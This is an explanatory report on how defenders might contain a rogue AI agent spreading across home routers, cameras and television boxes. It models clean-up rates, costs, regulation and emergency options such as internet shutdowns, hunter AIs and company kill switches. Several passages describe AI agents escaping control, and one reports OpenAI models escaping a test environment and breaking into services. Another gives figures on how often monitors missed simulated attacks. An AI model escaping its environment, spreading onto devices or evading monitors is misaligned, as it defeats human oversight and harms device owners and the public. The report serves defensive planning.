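| Half-life of infections | Basis | 99% clean | Last of a million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Assumed | 200 days | 620 days |
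| 104 days | QSnatch, from the 30% left after 180 days | 1.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 1 year | Assumed | 6.6 years | 21 years |
| 77 weeks | Conficker, median country | 9.8 years | 31 years |

Clearing a small share of the devices would take most of the time. If the number of infected devices halved every 30 days, defenders would clean the first 900,000 of a million in about 100 days, but the last ten alone would take about 127 days. The size of the outbreak matters much less than the speed of removal. Ten million devices would take only 100 days longer than one million, while halving the removal rate would double the total time. The 620-day total is an average, and there is a 5 percent chance that the whole clean-up would take more than about 727 days.

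Assuming a constant clean-up rate is probably too optimistic, because the quickest owners act first and those who remain are slower. About 20 percent of the QSnatch infections disappeared in the first week, which corresponds to a half-life of 22 days. Between day 76 and day 180, the share still infected fell from 50 to 30 percent, which corresponds to a half-life of about 140 days.

Even a small group of slow owners can determine how long clean-up takes. If 990,000 of the million devices have a 30-day half-life and the other 10,000 have a one-year half-life, the average time until the last device is clean rises from 620 days to about 14 years.

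### Outpacing an agent that is still spreading

Now suppose that the number of infected devices doubles every five days, which is within the range that the television-box experiment suggested. The growth rate is then

ln 2 / 5 ≈ 0.139 a day

This growth already accounts for ordinary removal, such as owners throwing old boxes away. To stop it, defenders would have to remove infections at an additional rate of more than 0.139 a day. That means cleaning about 13 percent of all infected devices every day, or half every five days, including those infected since the clean-up started.

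| Extra removal per day | Share of infected devices cleaned daily | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Infections double every 5 days |
| 0.100 | 10% | Double every 18 days |
| 0.139 | 13% | Stay level |
| 0.200 | 18% | Halve every 11 days |
| 0.277 | 24% | Halve every 5 days |

The workload depends heavily on when the clean-up begins. With 1,000 infected devices, defenders would have to clean 13 percent, or about 130, a day. At this growth rate, 1,000 infections become a million in 50 days, and they would then have to clean 130,000 a day. For comparison, the FBI's removal of PlugX averaged about 30 computers a day.

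A walled garden comes close to the necessary speed in some conditions. Over the full 14 days of the trial by Çetin and colleagues, infections disappeared at an average rate of about 0.18 a day in the walled garden and 0.10 without a warning. The walled garden therefore added about 0.08 a day, which is too slow. Over the first five days, when the most responsive customers acted, it added about 0.24, which would be fast enough. But a restart could remove this malware, and the provider already knew which customers had it. If providers could identify only half of the infected households, the overall effect would be roughly half as large.

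Persistent malware takes much longer to clean up. Even with repeated emails, QSnatch infections disappeared at a rate of only about 0.007 a day. Offsetting a five-day doubling time would require extra removal at roughly 20 times that rate.

### How many devices defenders would have to protect

Defenders can also slow an agent by protecting devices it has not reached yet. How many they need to protect depends on how many new infections each infected device causes. Suppose that ordinary removal has a 30-day half-life, or 0.0231 a day. For infections to grow by 0.139 a day in spite of it, each infected device must cause about 0.162 new infections a day. It stays infected for 1/0.0231, or about 43 days, so in total it causes

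0.162 × 43.3 ≈ 7

new infections while nearly all the other vulnerable devices are still uninfected. If defenders protect a share *p* of the vulnerable devices, that number falls to 7 × (1 − *p*). It drops below one, and the outbreak shrinks, when *p* exceeds 6/7, or about 86 percent.

A device counts as protected if the agent cannot get in, whether because of an update, a new password, a firewall or an unplugged cable. If more than 14 percent of the vulnerable devices are unpatchable, updating all the others cannot reach the threshold unless some of the unpatchable ones are shielded or disconnected.

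If cleaned devices remain vulnerable and defenders do nothing beyond ordinary removal, the infection levels off with about 86 percent of vulnerable devices infected at any one time. New infections replace the ones that owners remove.

Combining the two methods makes each target easier to reach. If defenders protected half of the vulnerable devices, the doubling time would lengthen from 5 days to 12. They could then stop the growth with an extra removal rate of only 0.058 per day, less than the walled garden added over two weeks.

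### What could change these numbers

The calculations assume that every infected device is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. This is a fair approximation for malware like Mirai, which tries addresses at random, but a worse one for an agent that spreads within homes and offices. Farooq and Zhu (2019), in *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks*, model malware that passes only between devices within radio range. In their model, a device with many neighbors is both easier to infect and more disruptive to take offline for repair, so defenders have to choose how often to clean devices with many neighbors and those with few. If some devices have many more connections than others, protecting the best-connected ones first could stop an outbreak with less than 86 percent coverage. But 86 percent may not be enough if the unprotected devices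 are all in one country, because the agent could keep spreading there.

The rates may not stay constant either. Asghari and colleagues tried fitting standard epidemic models to Conficker but gave up because these models usually assume fixed rates, which might hold for a few weeks but not for six years, and because in some countries quite different values fitted the data equally well. A doubling time from the first two weeks of an outbreak is therefore useful for planning the third week, but not for predicting the following year.

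Removals are not independent, although the formula for the last device assumes they are. One automatic update could clean 50,000 routers overnight and shorten the wait considerably. But if nobody can write an update for a particular device model, thousands of devices may all stay infected.

An agent that tries different routes would make protection less reliable. Even if defenders protected every vulnerable device in the world, and each device blocked 80 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, each infection would still cause 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 others, and the outbreak would keep growing, though more slowly. The low reinfection rate among quarantined Mirai customers is weak evidence that protection would hold against such an agent, because Mirai didn't adapt to what those customers had changed.

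A shortage of suitable hardware would help defenders. If an agent used a million routers as relays but could run its model only on 20,000 servers, the model could spread only among those servers. Defenders would then reach the 86 percent threshold by protecting about 17,000 machines instead of 860,000. Hardware limits would also hinder an agent that split its model across groups of 15 television boxes. If each box had a 30-day half-life, a group would lose its first box after about three days on average, and the agent would have to keep finding replacements to stay running.

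Scarce hardware can also make a clean-up look more successful than it is. Once an agent has taken half of the servers it can use, half of its attempts reach machines it already controls, and its growth rate falls from 0.139 to about 0.058 a day even if defenders do nothing. Officials might credit their own work for the slowdown, but if they then returned the cleaned servers to use with the same flaws, the agent could infect them again.

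## Blocking, replacing or disabling devices that cannot be repaired

When no update exists for an infected device, defenders can block some of its traffic, disconnect it, replace it or permanently disable it. Any of these can help stop an outbreak. An unpatchable camera that an agent can no longer reach counts toward the 86 percent of vulnerable devices that defenders might have to protect, whether it has been placed behind a filter or discarded.

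The table lists the options from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates that assume defenders already know which devices are infected.

| Measure | Who can do it | Time needed | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter certain traffic | Internet provider or network manager | Hours | Some legitimate services stop working | The malicious code and any traffic the filter lets through |
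| Isolate the device | Owner or network manager | Minutes per device | The device loses its online functions | The code, and a path to anything on the same isolated network |
| Disconnect the customer | Internet provider | Minutes | The household loses phone, work and other services | The code, which can resume when the connection does |
| Recall or replace the device | Maker, seller, provider or owner | Weeks to years | Perhaps $70 to $255 per device | Every device that nobody returns |
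| Disable the device for good | Lawfully, the owner, or the maker through an update | Hours to days | The device, and possibly harm to people who rely on it | Other vulnerable devices |

### Filtering, isolating and disconnecting

A provider can discard traffic to known command servers, as Lumen did with Kimwolf. It can also block incoming connections to the remote login service that Mirai used. This filter suits unpatchable devices because it blocks that route of infection without changing the device. In a laboratory test by Çetin and colleagues, Mirai reinfected a router within two minutes, which the filter would probably have prevented. The few customers who log in to their devices from outside would need an exception.

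Filtering is less reliable against an agent that varies its attacks, since the provider has to know which service to block. A provider's filter also can't stop one device from infecting another in the same home. Providers can detect a device that sends out floods of traffic much more easily than one that quietly relays an agent's messages. They also have good reason to block a camera that takes part in such a flood. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes attacks by the Aisuru botnet that exceeded most organizations' defenses and often disrupted internet service for people who weren't the target.

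An owner can isolate a single device, such as a camera, by putting it on a separate guest network or blocking its internet access in the router's settings. The camera may still record to a local disk. A television box can't stream without internet access, so its owner will probably reconnect it. If the router is infected, its own settings can't be trusted to isolate anything, and isolating the router from outside cuts off the whole household's internet access.

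Disconnecting a customer is quick, but it harms people who did nothing wrong. It can cut off a phone line that runs over the internet, leaving the household unable to call an ambulance. False alarms would also disconnect some households that have no infection. A walled garden is less severe because it leaves email and banking available.

### The routers that died in October 2023

Between October 25 and 27, 2023, somebody destroyed a very large number of home and small-office routers belonging to customers of one American internet provider. Black Lotus Labs did not name the provider, but Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024) identified it as Windstream.

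The routers showed a steady red light, and a factory reset did not help. Black Lotus Labs found that the attackers had used Chalubo, a common type of malware, and thinks they probably corrupted the firmware. It did not recover the destructive part of the code or find out how the attackers got in. It is confident that the damage was deliberate, partly because the attack affected only one provider, whereas a faulty update would normally affect one manufacturer's devices on many networks.

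The usual figure is more than 600,000 routers of three models (The Hacker News, 2024). Black Lotus Labs revised its report about a week later to say "hundreds of thousands". Internet scans had shown 49 percent of the provider's modems disappearing, but some may have disappeared because of the provider's own efforts to limit the damage. The researchers now think the attack mainly hit ActionTec routers. About 179,000 addresses with ActionTec devices disappeared between October 27 and 28. That comparison covers only one day and only devices visible from the internet, so the true total could be much higher.

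Windstream eventually concluded that the routers were beyond repair and sent customers new ones, according to Newsio's *Mystery malware destroys 600,000 routers from a single ISP during 72-hour span* (2024). One subscriber put the household's losses at more than $1,500, mostly from lost business. Much of Windstream's territory was rural, and Black Lotus Labs warned that the outage may have cut off residents from emergency services, farmers from crop monitoring during the harvest, and health workers from patients' records.

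Black Lotus Labs does not say when every customer had a working router. At an assumed rate of 10,000 routers a day, a provider would take two months to ship 600,000.

This was an easy case for mass replacement in several ways. One company was responsible for all the routers, knew where its customers lived and had to stock only a few models. The customers also had a strong reason to cooperate because they had no internet. An owner whose infected router still works lacks that reason and may not install the replacement.

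The provider had to replace the routers because of the damage. Chalubo itself would have been much easier to remove, since the version that Black Lotus Labs examined ran only in memory and apparently could not survive a restart.

### What a million replacements might cost

The table gives a rough range for replacing a million household devices. Its inputs are assumptions, except for two that come from published work: the $55 that Zhou and Freeman paid for each television box, and the finding by Çetin and colleagues that about half of quarantined customers called the help desk.

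| Cost per device | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | $55 | $150 | Price of a cheap television box; assumed price of a better router |
| Delivery, and return of the old device | $10 | $20 | Assumed |
| Help desk | $5 | $10 | Half of customers call, at an assumed $10 to $20 a call |
| Installation | $0 | $75 | Owner does it; or an assumed one-hour visit by a technician |
| Total | $70 | $255 | |

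At $70 to $255 each, a million replacements would cost $70 million to $255 million, and replacing 600,000 routers would cost $42 million to $153 million. These figures exclude customers' own losses. In the case of a million replacements, if one household in a hundred lost $1,500, that would add $15 million.

The low figure is probably an underestimate for television boxes, because another unbranded $55 box might arrive with malware in its firmware. The replacement would have to come from a maker that issues updates.

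Labor may be a tighter limit than money. A technician who makes six visits a day completes about 132 in a month of 22 working days, so a million visits in a month would take about 7,600 technicians. In the same month, an agent that doubled its infections every five days would multiply them by 64. Replacement is too slow to stop an outbreak growing that fast, and makes more sense once filters or other measures have halted the growth.

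### Recalls and remote shutdown

A recall can shift the cost from owners to the maker, but only if the maker is solvent and can be identified. Identifying the maker was easy for Barracuda's appliances but may be impossible for an unbranded television box. Recalls also miss devices in drawers, second homes and second-hand shops.

A manufacturer can sometimes disable recalled devices that people don't return. In December 2016, after recalling its Galaxy Note 7 phone because of battery fires, Samsung released an update that stopped phones still in use in the United States from charging. The mobile operator Verizon at first refused to distribute it, because some customers had no other phone. Samsung had already offered customers a refund or exchange, and it knew exactly which product to disable. This approach needs a working update channel, which many unpatchable devices lack.

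### Worms that were meant to help

Some programmers have tried to secure or disable other people's devices without permission, using worms that spread much like malware. In *AntibIoTic* (2017), De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues compared several of these worms with one they had designed but not yet built.

The main arguments for such a worm are its speed and reach. Owners can take months to act, as many did with QSnatch, while a worm could in principle spread as fast as the malware it was competing with. It could also reach devices whose owners haven't been identified, and devices in countries whose police refuse to help.

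The Linux.Wifatch worm, which security researchers described in 2015, protected devices from other malware and told owners that their devices were insecure. Its creators published the source code and explained their aims. The protection disappeared when a device restarted, which De Donno and colleagues identify as the main weakness of such worms.

The AntibIoTic worm was supposed to last longer. It would remove other malware, warn the owner and, if the owner did nothing, try to change the password or install an update. It would leave once the device was secure. De Donno and colleagues wanted the code to be public and the administrators to have as little discretion as possible, ideally only the power to release one device or shut down the whole network.

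This plan suits neglected devices better than unpatchable ones. A worm can't install an update that nobody has written, and some devices have passwords that nobody can change. AntibIoTic would have to stay on such a device for as long as it was in use, so the owner would still have an uninvited program on it. Changing a password could also lock the owner out, and a factory reset to regain access might restore the old password.

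De Donno and colleagues also acknowledged that breaking into a device without its owner's consent is a crime in several countries, and that criminals or intelligence agencies might take over a network of "good" infections. They wrote that this path "should not be taken by anyone", and justified the proposal only on the grounds that the situation was out of control. They suggested that some owners might welcome the help, because in some countries an owner may be liable for an attack from an unprotected device.

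Hajime illustrates the problem of trust. De Donno and colleagues class it as a vigilante worm because it blocked other malware and left messages for owners. But its unknown operator could make it spread faster at will, and did so in March 2018. Owners had no say in that and no assurance about what the operator would later do with the network.

BrickerBot appeared in 2017. According to De Donno and colleagues, it usually tried to secure a device without harming it, but if that failed it often left the device permanently unusable. Its author claimed to have disabled two million devices.

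There is a serious case for permanently disabling devices that cannot be repaired. A disabled camera can't attack anyone, relay messages for an AI agent or be reinfected. An owner who might have ignored emailed warnings will notice that it has stopped working. The loss also falls on the person who bought an insecure product rather than on the strangers it was attacking. By that standard, BrickerBot succeeded where milder worms couldn't. De Donno and colleagues still refused to count it as a legitimate way to secure a device.

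They were right, mainly because of the risk of error. Antonakakis and colleagues could not identify most of the Mirai-infected devices they examined. Someone disabling such devices would therefore have to spare most of them or break equipment without knowing what it did. If he disabled a million devices and one in a thousand did something essential, such as monitoring a patient, about a thousand essential devices would stop working. The 2023 attack on the ActionTec routers shows some of the harm that even ordinary home equipment can cause when it fails all at once.

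The owner also gets no warning, replacement or chance to object. The FBI's KV operation had prior tests, a judge's approval and changes that owners could undo. A worm's author offers none of these safeguards and may well face the same criminal charges as Mirai's author. Similar objections would apply to a defensive AI agent released to hunt a rogue one.

### Equipment that has to keep running

A household can unplug a suspect camera and lose very little, but a hospital can't unplug an infusion pump while a patient depends on it. A building manager who shuts down a controller may stop the heating, ventilation or lifts. In a factory, a sudden stop can damage machinery or injure someone.

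A repair that is harmless on a home router can be dangerous on equipment that must keep running. Operators often need to test a software change before installing it, and a restart may have to wait for planned maintenance. When Medtronic recalled its insulin pumps, patients still needed insulin every day. A safe recall of that kind has to supply the replacement first.

Official instructions for network equipment make some allowance for this. The US directive on unsupported equipment requires agencies to immediately patch edge devices that can take a patch, unless doing so would break mission-critical functions, according to Help Net Security. If an organization can't replace an unsupported device at once, CISA advises running the latest software the maker released for it. That fixes older flaws but not any that researchers find later. CISA's 2025 order on Cisco firewalls required agencies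 to isolate infected devices but leave them switched on.

Isolating medical or industrial equipment usually means cutting off its internet access while keeping the connections it needs to do its work. A ventilation controller may need to communicate with only one control desk, so a firewall can block everything else. Before isolating the equipment, staff should check that it still works without its outside connections and that they can operate it by hand if it doesn't.

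Isolating a controller or pump can be easier than isolating a television box, because many controllers and pumps do their main job without the internet. But malicious code on the isolated network would still be next to the equipment, and a technician's laptop or memory stick could carry it in or out. Isolation gives operators time, perhaps years, to arrange a replacement, but it does not clean the device.

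### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Governments can also reduce the number of unpatchable devices that people buy. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, the broadest of the current rules, applies in full from December 11, 2027. From then on, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, provide a way to deliver security updates and, where applicable, set those updates to install automatically by default.

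Support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later. This could help with clean-up as well as prevention, because an owner who resets an old router could still get the maker's last fixes.

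National authorities will be able to order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk. If the maker doesn't act, the authorities can restrict or recall it themselves. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One part of the Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The maker must also tell affected users, and a national response team may do so if the maker fails to. This duty covers products that were already on the market, so it could give defenders early notice of an agent's way into old equipment, but it does not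 oblige makers to write fixes for those products.

The Act's other requirements don't apply to products that makers placed on the market before December 11, 2027, unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. A router that entered the market the day before could run until the end of 2037 without coming under the support rules. A newer router with the minimum support could become unpatchable at the end of 2032. People find many flaws only after support ends, so the Act will mostly delay this problem.

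The Act does not fully solve the problem of failed companies either. It requires a maker that is about to close to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. A warning would have helped owners of Zavio's cameras plan, but they still would not have received an update.

### British and American rules

Britain's rules took effect earlier, on April 29, 2024, but require less. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires each product's password to be unique or chosen by the user, which addresses the weakness Mirai relied on. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and how long, at minimum, they will provide updates.

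The regulations set no minimum length for that period, but a maker can't shorten it after publishing it. The duty covers only hardware and software that can receive updates, so it apparently doesn't apply to a camera with no update mechanism, like the ones Cybereason examined in 2016.

The UK's product security regime exempts medical devices, most laptops and desktop computers, approved smart meters and vehicle charge points, though other rules cover some of them. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), it also doesn't apply to used products, so an old router can be resold with its old password. In a November 2025 debate, a minister described importers and retailers as important barriers to insecure products (Hansard, *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)*, 2025). The debate was about a change, now in the regulations,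 that accepts Japanese and Singaporean security labels as proof of compliance. This saves manufacturers from repeating tests but doesn't bring any older device under the rules.

BOD 26-02, the American directive CISA issued in February 2026, is the only one of the three that requires anyone to remove equipment already in use. Besides meeting the deadlines for listing and replacing devices whose support has already ended, agencies have 18 months, until about August 2027, to remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified. Within two years they must have a continuous process for finding devices nearing the end of support. Help Net Security notes that CISA can't fine an agency that misses a deadline, though CISA and the White House budget office track progress.

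The directive covers routers, firewalls and similar equipment in federal civilian agencies. Households, private companies and state governments can follow it voluntarily, but households get no money to replace old routers.

Devices already in homes will therefore disappear mostly as people throw them away. If every new product were patchable from tomorrow and half of the remaining unpatchable devices went out of use every five years, a quarter of today's unpatchable devices would still be running after ten years and one in sixteen after twenty. Governments could speed this up by paying for replacements. At the per-device rates above, replacing the million devices that Wang and colleagues found running at least five years past their end-of-life date would cost $70 million to $255 million, provided that their owners could be found.

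## Emergency measures against an AI spread worldwide

If a dangerous AI were already running on computers worldwide, a government might not have years to replace unsafe routers. RAND, an American research organization that advises governments, has studied faster measures. Its paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would deprive the rogue AI of computing resources or find and destroy it.

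Vermeer chose these options because they could have worldwide reach and the United States might be able to use them quickly without other countries' agreement. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data center. He also assumed an extreme emergency, in which the AI is about to cause a catastrophe for humanity and threatens the continuity of the US government. An agent that only relayed traffic through home routers would not justify any of the three.

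Vermeer does not discuss routers, cameras or television boxes separately, so any conclusion about how the options would affect them is an inference from his analysis and from past botnets, not a RAND finding.

### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes at the edge of space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes a surge of voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components attached to it. A slower part of the pulse can damage the power grid.

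The strongest effects cover a fairly small area. The weapon generally has to explode below 100 kilometers to produce peak fields on the ground, and fields above 75 percent of the peak then cover only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, with pauses of unknown length for the atmosphere to recover. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

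0.10 × 150,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

Even then, the pulses might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Many modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer argues that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

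He also doubts that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose the power, communications and computers they needed to fight it. And he doubts that other nuclear powers would hold back, because the launches would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". He concludes that pulses may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power to a data center or a region would be better if defenders knew where the AI was running.

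An electromagnetic pulse looks even worse as an option against an agent in people's homes. Data centers are a limited set of targets, but routers are almost everywhere people live. Vermeer calculates that covering all the world's land would take 1,500 detonations. Many household devices would probably fail, because an ordinary house shields them less than a metal building would and long cables pick up more of the pulse. But the agent could survive in devices that only needed a reset, since a reset doesn't remove code stored in flash, and in devices that were switched off in a drawer, which might escape damage.

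### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

One emergency measure is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all those providers at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

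Another target is the Domain Name System, which has 13 root servers at the top, run by 12 organizations. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical target. Many other servers keep copies of the records, so lookups would not fail immediately, but most would probably fail after a day. However, an AI could avoid lookups by using stored records or contacting numerical addresses directly.

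The third way is to disconnect the internet's physical links. Networks meet at more than 1,000 internet exchanges, and undersea cables carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some traffic, so even a successful operation would probably slow the internet without stopping it.

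These measures would affect small devices in different ways. A router or camera that depends on a model in another country would go idle if it lost contact, as it would if defenders redirected it to a sinkhole. Television boxes on the same provider's network might be able to reach one another without an exchange or an undersea cable. The boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment probably exchanged only a few kilobytes a second, so a slow remaining connection could be enough. Losing domain names would stop malware that depends on them, but not a peer-to-peer botnet. A factory's internal network would keep working, so an agent already inside could keep spreading from one controller to the next.

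### Cleaning up without the internet

Any of the three kinds of shutdown would, as Vermeer writes of routing, "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". People would have to eradicate it by some other means and coordinate that work without the internet.

Household devices would be particularly hard to clean with the internet off, because most ways of cleaning them in large numbers need a connection. Routers download their updates, the FBI sent its removal commands online, and providers warn many customers by email. Owners would have to restart, reset or unplug their devices themselves, and governments might have to contact them by radio, television or post. Shops could hand out updates on memory sticks, but only if the maker had written an update and the device could install it from a stick.

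An internet shutdown would give defenders one advantage, because malware like Mirai could not reinfect a restarted router from outside until the connection came back. Another device in the home might still reinfect it. A whole country could restart its routers on the same day, and owners could change weak passwords before reconnecting. But infections stored in flash memory would survive the restart, and flaws that no update can fix would remain.

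The danger would come when the internet was restored. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts defenders back where they started, and that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on devices in many places. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on his work, so their agreement is not fully independent, but the argument is sound for small devices.

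If the clean-up missed 300 of every million infected devices and infections again doubled every five days, the agent could grow from 300 devices to a million in about two months, or fewer than 12 doublings, provided that enough devices were still vulnerable. Defenders would therefore want to keep the internet off until they had found nearly every copy. But cleaning even 99 percent of the devices could take 200 days or more. A shutdown that long would itself be a disaster, because banks, emergency services and industrial control systems all depend on the internet.

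### AI tools that starve or hunt

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

The hunter and the vermin would both have to break into computers and adapt to an opponent trying to stop them. The hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it can't be both controllable and strong enough, because it might lose if it had less independence than the rogue AI and might become a second rogue AI if it had as much. The vermin present a similar problem. An off switch would let people shut them down after the crisis, but the rogue AI might also use it to defeat them.

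The hunter might have one large advantage in computing power. Its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to run on stolen machines. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, as long as ability depends on computing power.

That argument seems strongest for small devices. 量子位 reported an estimate that a botnet of two million television boxes would give an agent about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. A large data center has thousands of these chips, and a hunter could use them to study hundreds of device models and prepare a separate removal method for each.

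Computing power wouldn't solve every problem, though. Many devices are behind home routers and refuse outside connections. The rogue AI could also close the flaw it had used, as Hajime did to keep out other malware. A hunter too large to run on a router would have to run elsewhere and connect over the internet, so it could not operate during an internet shutdown. This fits Vermeer's suggested order for combining the options, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and electromagnetic pulses only if everything else has failed.

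Vermin would be a poor choice for routers. Relaying messages takes so little processing power that vermin would have to overload a router to stop it, which would also cut off the household's connection. They might work better against television boxes that run a model together, because slowing one box would delay the other 14. Either tool would raise the same objections about consent and damage as the well-meant worms of the 2010s, on a much larger scale.

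Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative, and he doubts that even all three together would be enough. His case against them is convincing, but it applies to measures that one country takes alone and in a hurry. He thinks governments and companies that had planned together could respond faster and more locally, with less damage.

### What AI companies can shut down

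AI companies already have ways to stop their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which runs a public model repository. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the procedure OpenAI has since introduced. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

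The alert itself should arrive within 30 minutes of detection (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), so a suspicious training run or evaluation could continue for up to an hour. Even an hour is much faster than any botnet takedown. OpenAI wants to make shutdowns fully automatic in severe cases. It also says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, though it could make that judgment only in hindsight.

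A pause rule works only if the monitor detects the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios's coverage of the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Newer monitors may do better, but at those detection rates an agent could often act unnoticed.

A company can switch off a model on its own servers for everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* explains that Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all of them. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the department lifted the controls.

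Neither company could do this to a copy running on somebody else's television box, because the developer wouldn't receive its requests or be able to monitor its reasoning. MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch" has the same limit. It stops a business's AI agents by blocking the credentials they use, but an agent that has broken into a router through a flaw doesn't need those credentials. Company shutdowns would still help against infected devices that relied on a hosted model.

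Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid license. Such chips could eventually deny an agent the powerful servers it might use to direct small devices. The license requirement would not affect the ordinary processors in routers and television boxes, or AI chips already in use without it.

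### Who would be in charge?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines who in the United States could stop an AI that had escaped its operator's control. It sets out six steps, from monitoring to cutting the electricity. It covers AI systems in data centers, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail, according to Colgan and colleagues | On household devices (inference) |
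|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely | No company monitors the copies |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials that nobody knows about | The owner or internet provider would have to disconnect each device |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control | All copies are on such hardware |
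| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Millions of owners would have to unplug something |
| Order networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough | Providers could do this for infections they know about |
| Cut the power | Utility or government | Backup power, or hardware abroad | Most homes have no backup, but stored code runs again when power returns |

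Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. They acknowledge that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other hardware before officials find it and issue an order.

RAND has tested the question of command in a series of games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four groups that played the members of the National Security Council who advise the president. The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread around the world.

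The players first had to identify the culprit. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. It would be hard to do both, but they found some measures that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

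Infected home routers would probably make this problem worse. State hackers have used such routers as cover, so investigators who traced an agent's attack to them might well suspect a government, even if the agent had not intended to mislead anyone.

The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines. It would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies, many of them foreign, that made and ran them. Players in one game pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so officials would need a separate secure system. All four groups wanted the US and Chinese governments to have set up a private channel in advance.

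Two groups discussed what the public should do but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the response. For household devices, officials could avoid much of this dispute by asking people to unplug them.

These games are better evidence of what officials think they lack than of how a government would perform. Each lasted two hours, and the organizers told the players who was responsible, which investigators in a real crisis might not discover for weeks. Smith and colleagues counted 33 analysts and 17 current or former officials among the 50 participants.

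A separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies had no common framework for responding to a loss of control and no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Delay could let an agent on small devices spread much further. If infections doubled every five days, the number of infected devices would quadruple during ten days of argument over whether the outbreak was an emergency.

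The American government's national AI Action Plan also left open questions about authorities and implementation (CNAS, 2025). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July 2026, would fill part of this gap. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to shut down a model. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

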